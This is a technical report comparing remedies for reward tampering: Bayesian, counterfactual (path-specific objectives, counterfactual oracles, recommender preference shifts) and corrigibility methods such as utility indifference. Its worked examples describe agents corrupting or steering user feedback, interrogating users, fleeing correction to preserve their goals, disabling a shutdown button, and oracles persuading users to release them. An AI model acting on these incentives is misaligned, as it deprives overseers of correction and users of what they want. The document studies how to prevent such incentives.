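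Their conclusion from this argument became weaker over time. In 2019 they claimed that the Bayesian agent has no incentive to tamper with its feedback. In 2021 they claimed only that, under the three assumptions, its one possible incentive concerning the feedback is to make it more informative about the user's reward function. That is often welcome, because it gives the agent a reason to ask good questions and repair a broken microphone. But in their own example, the agent might also forcefully interrogate the user to find out more.

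The prior and the likelihood could each stop the agent from interrogating the user with threats. If the prior reflects that people dislike interrogation, the agent counts the user's distress against the plan. If the likelihood models answers given under threat as whatever ends the interrogation soonest, the agent gains no information from threats. But if the designer never considered threats and the likelihood models every answer as sincere, the agent expects to learn as much from a frightened user as from a calm one. Both safeguards depend on the designer having chosen the right probabilities.

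### Who supplies the likelihood

An agent can learn much of what it needs to know about the world by observation. For example, it can try many times to get a diamond, see how often it succeeds, and estimate the success rate at 25%. To learn the likelihood this way, it would need a record of feedback paired with what the user really wanted each time, but it never observes the user's reward function or the rewards that function assigns. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent cannot learn the likelihood from data within the model, so the designer has to specify it.

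The designer also has to specify the prior, but mistakes in the prior are usually easier to repair than mistakes in the likelihood. Enough good feedback will outweigh a poor prior, unless the prior gives the truth zero probability. A mistaken likelihood distorts how the agent interprets each new piece of feedback, so more feedback can make its beliefs less accurate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the likelihood by assuming that people tend to choose what serves their own goals. The usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is what the choice is worth under θ and β controls how reliably the person picks the best option. If naming the right object is worth 1 to the user and naming the wrong one is worth 0, a user with a β of 2.2 names the right object 90% of the time.

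This may be a fair description of a sincere user, but as Everitt and colleagues point out, it does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with, which need not follow anyone's goals. In the hypothetical city, such a likelihood would count each vote the system entered itself as a 90% reliable report from a citizen. To avoid this, the designer would have to specify in advance what feedback looks like after every form of tampering the agent might discover. A designer who could do that could probably block most of them directly.

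In the appendix to the 2019 version, the Bayesian agent does as well as the agents using the other two remedies. Everitt and colleagues say it has special help, because the example supplies a correct likelihood that marks the fool as uninformative.

### A fool the designer trusts

The 2019 version also considers a designer who trusts the expert and the fool equally. The following numbers, which do not come from any of the papers, illustrate how that mistake can bring tampering back.

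Suppose the designer writes a likelihood in which the expert and the fool each name the right object 90% of the time. The agent also has a predictive model, trained on its observations, from which it has learned that the fool always says "rock". As before, the episode has two actions, and the expert has just said "diamond".

The agent starts from even odds, so the expert's answer raises its belief that the user wants diamonds to 0.9. Two attempts at a diamond are now worth 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45.

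The agent knows that the fool will say "rock" if asked. Under the designer's likelihood, this answer has a probability of 0.9 if the user wants rocks and 0.1 if the user wants diamonds. It therefore multiplies the odds of diamonds by 1/9, from 9:1 to 1:1. One rock is then worth 0.5, so asking the fool and taking a rock beats the two attempts at a diamond.

The tampering pays only because prediction and inference use different models of the fool:

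| Model that predicts the fool's answer | Model that interprets his answer | Belief in diamonds after asking him | Value of asking him first | Value of two diamond attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "rock" | Always says "rock" | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 90% reliable | 90% reliable | 0.5 or 0.988 (average 0.9) | 0.293 | 0.45 |
| Always says "rock" | 90% reliable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

An agent that is wrong about the fool in both models does not ask him. It expects him to confirm the expert with 82% probability, so asking him looks like a poor use of an action. The mixed agent behaves differently because it predicts the feedback with one set of probabilities and interprets it with another. In the derivation of the expected posterior, the probability of the feedback cancelled because the two sets were the same. When they differ, they no longer cancel, and the agent can foresee that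 its belief in diamonds will fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

A longer episode makes the problem much worse. With ten actions, the agent's best plan is to ask the fool twice, which raises its belief that the user wants rocks to 0.9, and then collect eight rocks. The user, who wants diamonds, receives none. The agent values this plan at 7.2, compared with 2.25 for ten attempts at a diamond.

An engineer could easily build such an agent. Everitt and Hutter note that separate components are convenient to design, and that full Bayesian reasoning in a single model is often computationally intractable. They warn that a separate reward predictor may give the agent an incentive to corrupt its feedback, especially if the predictor doesn't account for the possibility that the feedback is corrupt. Better learning can increase the danger, because the predictive model improves with experience while the likelihood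 stays as the designer wrote it. A more capable agent therefore has more opportunity to exploit the mismatch between the two.

Everitt and Hutter propose a test that the agent applies before following a policy. The agent uses its predictive model to calculate the probability that the reward predictor will, on average, assign to each possible reward function afterwards. It may follow the policy only if each of these averages equals the probability the reward predictor assigns now. Asking the fool fails the test because the probability assigned to diamonds would move from 0.9 to 0.5. Trying for diamonds without asking anyone passes.

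The test can also forbid honest learning. Suppose the predictive model has learned that the expert always repeats "diamond". Another visit to him would predictably raise the belief in diamonds from 0.9 to 0.988, so the test forbids that visit too. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that if the agent can predict the reward predictor perfectly, there may be no policy that passes. It helps somewhat to compare the expected belief with the belief expected under some default policy, instead of with the present belief.

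### What the feedback cannot settle

Another possible repair is to have the agent infer each source's reliability along with the user's wishes. Suppose the agent has heard the expert say "diamond" a hundred times and the fool say "rock" a hundred times. It can conclude that one of them is wrong, but not which. The user may want diamonds while the fool says "rock" regardless, or the user may want rocks while the expert says "diamond" regardless. Both hypotheses predict everything the agent has heard equally well, so its relative confidence in them stays the same as in its prior.

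Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state has a true reward, but the agent observes a reward that may be corrupted. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy. If the agent must allow for every possible true reward function and every possible form of corruption, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning that no method of learning does well without some assumption about the problem.

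The theorem applies when the feedback is a reward signal for the agent's present state. A Bayesian agent then has no incentive to corrupt the signal to change its belief. But Everitt and Hutter explain that it may still prefer corrupted states because it mistakenly believes they are good.

The 2017 paper also calculates how much feedback from other states the agent needs to escape this result. If at most q of the reports about a state are corrupt, 2q + 1 reports are enough, because the honest ones form a majority. In the case of the expert and the fool, if at most one witness is unreliable, a third who agreed with the expert would settle the question. The designer still has to know an upper limit on the number of corrupt sources, and a capable agent may be able to corrupt more of them than the designer expected. Everitt and Hutter report that the 2017 paper constructs an environment in which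 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails to prevent corruption. They leave open how to ensure that the feedback is rich enough for correct learning.

Feedback that consists of human behaviour is ambiguous in a different way, even when no one has corrupted it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions, both of which are unknown. Suppose the user picks up a rock. She may want rocks and be good at getting them. She may want diamonds and be so confused that she reliably picks the wrong object, or she may want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and more behaviour of the same kind will not show which is correct.

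Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent cannot work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour, because some absurd explanations, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does", fit equally well and are about as simple as any explanation can be. They conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about how people's wants relate to their behaviour, which the agent cannot learn by observing behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and it works to the extent that people err at random in pursuing their goals. If their errors are systematic, the agent will mistake them for preferences.

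Even if the assumption about rationality is right, the agent can be wrong about what the user could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this problem. Suppose the user takes a rock from a room that contains only rocks, but the agent believes it also contained diamonds. If the agent considers her choices 90% reliable, it becomes 90% confident that she prefers rocks, although her choice revealed nothing about her preference. The leading question that drew the answer "paperclips" misleads the agent in the same way. The paper found that the consequences depend on how the assumed options differ from the real ones. Some mismatches neither help nor hurt on average, while others lead the agent to believe the opposite of what it should.

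### Users who change their minds

The Bayesian remedy assumes that the user's reward function is fixed before the agent acts, so no arrow leads into it in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state that they consider a fixed task. Without that restriction, the argument against steering fails.

Suppose the agent can use one action to persuade a user who wants diamonds to want rocks instead, and this always works. If the agent scores each state by what the user wants at the time, persuading her and collecting a rock is worth 1, while two attempts at a diamond are worth 0.5. The same values led the ordinary agent to visit the fool. This time the agent has a correct prior and likelihood and reads the evidence correctly, but it changes the fact it was supposed to learn.

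The designer could instead tell the agent to serve what the user wanted at the start. The agent then gains nothing by persuading the user, but it also disregards every later change of mind, including those the user reached after careful thought and would defend.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extended the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the user's reward function can change over time, partly in response to the agent. They then compared eight definitions of what it means to serve such a user. Each one either permitted influence that the user might not want or made the agent too cautious, and they suggested that there may be no simple solution. Bayesian reasoning can help the agent learn what the user wants at a given time, but it cannot by itself determine which of the user's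 successive wishes should count.

The objection is strongest when an agent deals with one person for a long time on matters of taste or opinion. Someone who asks for a train ticket will probably want the same ticket a minute later, so assuming a fixed reward function does little harm in short, concrete tasks.

### The cost of the calculation

The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. For every policy, the agent must consider the sequences of feedback it might receive and compute a posterior for each. If there are k possible answers at each step, n steps produce up to kⁿ sequences, so ten steps with ten possible answers produce up to ten billion. The agent must then weigh each sequence against every reward function the user might have. Engineers therefore have to approximate. If the approximation predicts feedback with one model and interprets it with another, it can recreate the gap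 that gave the agent a reason to visit the fool.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made progress on reducing the computation this reasoning requires. The researchers built a cooperative game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing what the finished house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to consider one by one. The researchers extended AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching ahead with a neural network, so that the network also predicts the person's actions and the rewards. In a study with human players, the trained assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building.

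The Minecraft game also shows how a designer can get a likelihood from data. Experimenters can assign people goals and record what they do, which gives the pairs of goals and behaviour that a deployed agent never observes. This produces a better model of people than a formula alone, at least for goals that experimenters can assign. The data do not show how people behave when an assistant has pressured or misled them, unless the experimenters arrange for that too.

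## Counterfactual reasoning: using the feedback a safe policy would have received

The designer of a Bayesian agent has to specify how it should interpret all the feedback it receives, including feedback it has corrupted. Counterfactual reasoning aims to avoid this problem. The agent works out what feedback a fixed, safe policy would have received, derives its reward function from that hypothetical feedback, and uses that function to judge the real outcomes of its actions.

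Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change that function. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function and put that in. But suppose it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there, so the agent gains nothing by writing one.

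The same construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In each environment μ, a safe policy π leads to various complete histories with various probabilities, and the original learning process ρ assigns probabilities to reward functions for each history. Averaging over the histories gives a rule η that depends only on the environment:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The agent's own actions do not appear on the right-hand side. Armstrong's group built the comparison agent this way in the two-parent grid world, using a safe policy that walks straight to the mother.

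The safe policy can be a poor way of doing the job. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that works at the door of a concert venue and later at the bar. At the door, it can give people a wristband that marks them as adults, refuse them one, or ask for identification. Half of the people are adults, and appearance correctly shows whether someone is an adult in two thirds of cases. If the robot doesn't ask for identification, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the person and correct any mistake. The robot loses 1 point for each mistake the human finds and 1 point each time it asks for identification. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

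This robot gives everyone a wristband, because giving a wristband and then a drink to someone who looks under age is worth about 0.99 on these numbers, while refusing both is worth 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore make the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. Only adults would have had one, so the robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The safe policy would earn −1 per customer on average, because it loses reward on every identification check and then serves drinks at random. The robot uses this policy only to define whom it should serve and never follows it.

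### The algorithm

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm for agents with a reward model. The agent needs a causal model of the world, a safe policy, and a plain reward model that takes feedback at face value. It evaluates each policy it could follow in five steps:

1. It predicts the states and feedback that the policy would bring about.
2. It treats this predicted history as evidence and updates its causal model, including its beliefs about what the user wants.
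3. It uses the updated model to replay the episode with the safe policy choosing the actions, and predicts the feedback people would have given.
4. It feeds this imagined feedback to the plain reward model, which returns a reward function.
5. It uses that reward function to score the states from the first step.

The agent then averages over the histories it considers possible. The value of a policy is the expected value of

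Σ R(Sₖ; RM(D̃))

where the Sₖ are the states the policy itself brings about, D̃ is the feedback the safe policy would have received, and RM is the plain reward model.

The second step lets the agent learn from real feedback. If the agent has not yet heard from the expert, whom the safe policy would have asked, it can visit him. If he says "diamond", the agent learns that he would have said the same to the safe policy. The fool's answer doesn't help, because the safe policy would never have met the fool.

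In the worked example, the expert has said "diamond", and a safe policy that never visits the fool would have received no other feedback. The plain reward model therefore returns a reward function that rewards diamonds. Under this function, asking the fool and then taking a rock is worth 0, while two attempts at a diamond are worth 0.5, so the agent tries for diamonds. The Bayesian agent made the same choice, but only because its designer had marked the fool as uninformative. The counterfactual agent makes this choice even though its reward model would treat the fool's answer as accurate if it received it.

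### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual agent's objective with a twin network, a type of diagram that Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. Most nodes appear twice, once for what really happens and once for what would have happened under the safe policy. The two copies share the first state and the user's reward function, which no policy can change. Each reward has one incoming arrow from the real state and others from the imagined feedback.

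The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ remains, so the agent can still earn reward by doing something in the world. But real feedback no longer has an arrow to the rewards and can affect them only through the agent's later actions. As with the nurse's thermometer, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

Everitt and colleagues weakened their claim about this agent between versions, as they did for the Bayesian one. In 2019 they said it had no incentive to tamper with feedback. In 2021 they said that, under assumptions like those for the Bayesian agent, its only possible incentive to influence the real reward function is to make it more informative about what that function would have been under the safe policy. The agent might therefore still interrogate people to learn what they would have said if nobody had interrogated them.

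The 2019 version traces the idea to mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the ways a cause produces its effect. For example, an exercise course may lower blood pressure directly and also by changing what people eat. To isolate the direct effect, one can compare people's blood pressure with and without the course, assuming in both cases that they eat what they would have eaten without it. Pearl calls the difference the natural direct effect. In the counterfactual agent's objective, the policy corresponds to the course, the feedback to the diet, and the reward to blood pressure.

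### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this method beyond feedback. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, and so may the computer that runs the reward function. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this objective, the agent sets the delicate part to the value it would have had under some default behaviour and scores everything else as usual.

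In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but does not cause them in order to gain reward.

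*Path-Specific Objectives* gives three ways to estimate what the delicate part would have been. A policy baseline simulates a trusted policy, a state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, and a fixed baseline assumes it doesn't change. Farquhar and colleagues classify counterfactual reward modelling as a policy baseline. They classify planning with the present reward function, which the third remedy also uses, as a fixed baseline.

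Removing the incentive does not rule out side effects on the delicate part. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the path test for instrumental goals also applies to intention, so an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that lies on no path from its decision to its utility, but it may still do harm unintentionally. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They say that one example can prove a system unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

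### If the safe policy might ask the fool

The worked example depends on the safe policy never visiting the fool. A variant invented for this report shows what happens if that policy sometimes does.

Suppose the user wants diamonds. The safe policy starts beside the expert, is told "diamond", and then consults the fool with probability q. The plain reward model takes the whole imagined record as input and uses the latest answer, so it returns a reward function for rocks with probability q and one for diamonds with probability 1 − q. The agent applies the returned function to everything it collects. Two rocks have an expected value of 2q, and two attempts at a diamond have an expected value of 2 × 0.25 × (1 − q), or 0.5(1 − q). The two plans are equally good when q is 0.2, and the agent collects rocks when q is higher.

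| Chance that the safe policy asks the fool (q) | Two rocks | Two diamond attempts | Ask the fool, then take a rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent never gains by visiting the fool, because the visit uses up an action and does not affect the imagined feedback. When q is 0.3, the agent does not tamper, but it still brings two rocks to a user who wants diamonds. The learning process is uninfluenceable, but it tracks what a gullible assistant would have concluded.

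If an attempt at a diamond succeeds with probability p, the agent switches to rocks once q exceeds p/(1 + p). The harder the user's real goal is to achieve, the less error in the safe policy it takes to make the agent switch. The threshold is just under 5% when p is 5% and about 47% when p is 90%. The number of actions doesn't affect the threshold, because each extra action increases the value of both plans in the same proportion. For the ordinary agent, by contrast, a longer episode made visiting the fool more attractive.

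### Harmless, but still informative

The most obviously harmless policy is to do nothing, but the agent may not learn what the user wants that way. Suppose the episode started beside neither the expert nor the fool. A safe policy that stood still would receive no feedback, and the reward model might treat rocks and diamonds as equally likely to be what the user wants. Collecting two rocks would then have an expected reward of 1, and two attempts at a diamond 0.25, so the agent would collect rocks even if the user wanted diamonds.

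*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the same difficulty for agents that plan in an edited model of the world. A designer can always make such an agent indifferent to part of the world by deleting every reward from the model, but the agent then has no reason to do anything useful. It is harder to remove the unwanted incentive while keeping as much useful behaviour as possible.

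Everitt and colleagues suggest training the safe policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent, perhaps below human level, and then stopping. People would then be reacting to an assistant that is moderately useful but not capable enough to manipulate them.

Feedback on a safe policy would cover only what that policy does. A more capable agent creates situations that the safe policy never reaches, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them. The agent may also ignore a real objection if nobody would have raised it under the safe policy.

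### What it gains over Bayesian reasoning

The plain reward model uses only the imagined feedback that the safe policy would have received. If the safe policy does not influence people, the reward model can take their answers at face value, and the designer does not have to specify how a forged vote or a frightened answer relates to the user's wishes. People can still give wrong answers by mistake, even when nobody is influencing them.

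Unlike the Bayesian agent with mismatched models, this agent also cannot exploit flaws in its reward model. Even if it knows that the fool always says "rock" and that its reward model would treat his answer as reliable, visiting him does not add his answer to the feedback the safe policy would have received.

Another advantage is that the agent predicts things it can observe. The counterfactual agent uses the user's hidden reward function only to predict what people would say, and it can compare its predictions about what people say with what they actually say. Everitt and colleagues add that the designer's labels for the possible reward functions inside the model make no difference, as long as the model predicts the same feedback.

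The 2021 version states this advantage more strongly than the 2019 version, which said that the counterfactual agent may be less sensitive to some types of misspecified likelihood. The 2021 version says that the approach avoids the problem of specifying the likelihood, provided that the agent can learn the causal mechanisms behind the reward function and that these work the same way in the real and imagined worlds.

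That condition brings back part of the problem. Suppose the agent's repeated visits have made the expert so impatient that he says whatever will end the conversation. His answers are poor evidence of what he would have told the safe policy, and the agent has to account for that. It can learn how impatience affects people's answers only if it has observed them both patient and impatient. An agent that mistakes corrupted feedback for good evidence can still reach the wrong reward function, even though the reward model never uses the corrupted feedback directly.

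### When data cannot say what would have happened

Even perfect knowledge of how people respond on average may not be enough to work out what one person would have said. Suppose trials show that half of all users approve of an assistant that asks politely, and half approve of one that is pushy. These may be the same people, or everyone who approves of one may disapprove of the other. If a user has just approved of the pushy assistant, she would also have approved of the polite one in the first case, but not in the second. No trial can distinguish the two cases, because nobody can meet both assistants for the first time.

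Farquhar and colleagues report a general result from a 2005 paper by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if the agent's influence passes through an event that lies on both a path the designer wants to keep and one the designer wants to remove. This is normal for an agent that acts over several steps, because its first action changes the state, which affects both the later states that should count and the feedback that should not. To separate these effects, the agent would need to know how the same world develops when that state has two different values at once.

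Working out what feedback a safe policy would have received is easier in a simulation, where the programmer knows how every outcome arises and can rerun the same episode with a different policy. Outside a simulation, the designer has to make assumptions about how individual responses are related or settle for limits on the size of the effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their approximations remove the incentive to tamper even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as the estimates don't depend on the agent's action. A poor causal model would then give the agent the wrong reward function, but no reason to tamper.

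Counterfactual reasoning also requires a lot of computation. The 2019 version estimates that it needs about as much as full Bayesian reasoning, but cites some early work that uses neural networks to approximate counterfactual models.

### Oracles that are paid when nobody reads the answer

One way to avoid calculating a counterfactual is to make it happen occasionally. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applied this idea to oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle could still influence the world through its answers, for example by persuading its users to give it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that at least one answer would lead to the oracle's release and that the oracle would find it.

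Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only if nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an event E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. For a prediction o of a quantity F, the reward is

I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)². A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate of the average. Since a hidden answer cannot affect F, the oracle does best by predicting what F will be if nobody sees the prediction. An answer that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns nothing.

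The paper tests the design with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stays hidden, each company earns a fixed profit. If people read it, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, but the company earns 7.8 if people read that prediction. The oracle's error falls to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 for this company would be correct, so scoring the oracle on public predictions would reward it for pushing the profit well away from 6.

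Armstrong and O'Rourke have a similar method for the concert robot. They count a drink it serves only if a human happens to have checked the customer's identification. The robot can't control which customers the human checks, so it again serves only people it believes are adults.

This design does not need a causal model, because the hidden cases provide real examples of what happens when nobody reads the answer. But the oracle learns only from those cases, and users get no answer in them. An automatic system must also be able to score the answers without being open to manipulation. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, for example, doctors have to test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people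 read the second oracle's answer.

### Recommender systems that change what people like

A recommender system, like the one rewarded for clicks in *Agent Incentives*, can score well by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their policy baseline was the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. This baseline and the two others they tested all slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences still changed, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even a random recommender caused some change, and recommenders that predict well cause more because they show people the same topics more often.

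In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimated and penalised these changes. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict, before a new recommender was deployed, how users' preferences would develop under it. The records do not show preferences, so the researchers assumed a formula for how people choose among items given what they like. The model then learned which changes in preference best explained people's choices.

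To decide which changes were acceptable, they also defined some "safe shifts", such as the way a user's preferences would develop under a random recommender, rather than listing bad changes. For each item the user chooses, their measure takes how much she values it with the preferences the new recommender has given her and subtracts how much she would have valued it with the preferences from the safe shift. A large difference means the recommender is satisfying tastes it created. The subtracted term uses the counterfactual remedy's method, with the user's preferences in place of her feedback.

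In simulations, the learned model predicted preferences almost as well as one that knew exactly how the simulated users worked. The researchers compared three recommenders: one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, a short-sighted one, and one penalised for moving away from safe shifts. On their measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The penalised recommender still generated engagement.

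The experiment used simulated users, and real users' preferences may not change in the way the simulation assumed. A random recommender also only roughly approximates having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless recommendations. For example, it would penalize a recommender for introducing someone to jazz if she came to love it but would never have found it among random suggestions.

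## Corrigibility: planning as if the reward function will not change

Under the third remedy, corrigibility, the agent judges every future state by its current reward function. It therefore doesn't have to work out, as the counterfactual agent does, what feedback people would have given if it had followed a different policy.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

The first half of this idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward. Such a program could give itself a reward function that produces higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem. His solution was to have the program simulate the future and score it with its current reward function, so that changing the function later would not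 raise the score.

Write rₜ for the reward function that the reward model has produced by step t, and let k be the present step. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

Σ rₜ(Sₜ)

over the future steps t, so the function in force at each step scores the state at that step. Schmidhuber's change gives

Σ rₖ(Sₜ)

where the present function scores every future state. The agent might gain from a different rₖ, but the reward model settled rₖ before the agent chose its action, so the agent can no longer influence it.

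In the worked example, the expert has said "diamond", so the present function rewards diamonds. If the agent visits the fool, the next function rewards rocks, which is how the ordinary agent earned 1. The corrigible agent plans with the present function, under which a rock is worth 0, so it has no incentive to visit the fool.

Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Its weakness is that the agent may judge its plans by a different reward function at each step. In their example, an agent pushes rocks into a goal area for several steps, then has its reward function corrected and pushes them out again to make room for diamonds. The abbreviation TI refers to this time-inconsistency. Whether the agent tolerates correction depends on whether it considers such reversals when it plans.

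### The agent that foresees its own correction

A TI-considering agent takes future changes to its reward function into account by working backwards from the end of the episode. For the last decision, it finds the best action under each reward function it might have by then. For the decision before that, it treats those later choices as given and looks for the action that leads to the best outcome according to the reward function it has at the earlier step. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

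This calculation gives the agent a reason to avoid feedback. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents will try to preserve their goals, because a later self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that he assumes the agent considers time-inconsistency.

In one example, an agent in a grid world can walk past the user to have its mistaken reward function corrected. Two squares hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and these settings at first wrongly favour rocks. The ordinary agent changes the settings so that both objects earn reward, then collects both. The TI-considering agent leaves the settings alone, but it walks around the user to avoid the correction and gathers rocks.

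In the 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues describe how this agent flees both the expert and the fool. Either could redirect its later actions, and any redirection is a loss by its present reward function, regardless of which of them is right.

The causal influence diagram shows where the incentive comes from. Scoring the future with the present function removes the arrow from the later feedback D₂ to the reward R₃. A longer path remains:

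A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent's first action affects the feedback, the feedback changes the second action, and the second action changes the state that the first reward function scores. The second action is the agent's own, but it serves a different reward function, so the agent has a reason to control the second action through the first.

### The agent that does not

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the feedback will never redirect it. At each step it does the following:

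1. It takes the present state and the reward function that the reward model has produced from the feedback so far.
2. For each policy it could follow, it predicts the states that would result if it kept to that policy until the end of the episode.
3. It scores those states with the present reward function and adds up the scores.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total.
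5. It receives any new feedback, the reward model updates the reward function, and the agent begins again at the first step.

In the second step, the agent falsely assumes that it will keep its current policy, although new feedback may change its reward function and therefore its policy. The agent doesn't have to predict feedback or later reward functions, which makes the algorithm simpler than the TI-considering one.

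The diagram of what this agent optimises also lacks the arrow from D₂ to A₂. No path leads from the later feedback to a reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence the feedback at all. Everitt and colleagues note that this result is stronger than theirs for Bayesian and counterfactual agents, which may still seek more information.

In the worked example, the TI-ignoring agent assigns a value of 0 to asking the fool and then taking a rock, and 0.5 to trying for a diamond twice. It assigns 0.25 to asking the fool and then trying for a diamond, because it expects to keep looking for diamonds whatever the fool says. Asking the expert again and then trying for a diamond is also worth 0.25. Asking a question uses one of the agent's actions but otherwise brings no expected benefit or harm, so the agent neither seeks feedback nor avoids it.

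A variant, with illustrative numbers that come from none of the papers, shows how much this kind of planning differs from foresight. The user wants diamonds, and the agent has ten actions. It can reach the rocks and diamonds by a short route, which takes one action and passes someone who speaks without being asked, or by a long route, which takes three actions and passes nobody. As before, trying for a rock always succeeds, and trying for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time.

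| Person on the short route | Reward function at the start | Agent | Value of short route | Value of long route | What the user gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Rocks | Ordinary | 2.25 | 7 | 7 rocks |
| Expert | Rocks | TI-considering | 0 | 7 | 7 rocks |
| Expert | Rocks | TI-ignoring | 9 | 7 | 2.25 diamonds |
| Fool | Diamonds | Ordinary | 9 | 1.75 | 9 rocks |
| Fool | Diamonds | TI-considering | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 diamonds |
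| Fool | Diamonds | TI-ignoring | 2.25 | 1.75 | 9 rocks |

The TI-considering agent takes the long route both times, which protects the user from the fool but also prevents the expert's correction. The TI-ignoring agent takes the short route both times and accepts whatever feedback it gets there. When that feedback comes from the fool, the user ends up with nine unwanted rocks, even though the agent did not choose the route to hear the fool. The remedy removes the agent's motive for seeking bad feedback, but someone else has to make sure that the feedback it happens to receive is good.

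In the grid world, the TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds as intended, partly because the user stands on the direct path to the objects. If the user stood a few squares to one side, the agent would have no incentive to take a detour to be corrected.

### Utility indifference and safe interruptibility

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of "indifference" methods, each with one or more of three aims. The first is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second is to make the agent behave as if an event could never happen. The third is to change the agent's reward function as if the agent had not anticipated the change. The TI-ignoring design does the third.

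Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, pays the agent for being interrupted. Soares and his co-authors applied it in 2015 to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility function and another that rewards shutting down. Let N be the utility it expects from carrying on if nobody presses the button, S the utility it expects from shutting down if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. Without compensation it expects (1 − p)N + pS. If N is larger than S, it gains by making p smaller, for instance by disabling the button. If a press also brings a payment of N − S, it expects

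(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

and p drops out. The payment has equalised the two outcomes, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one.

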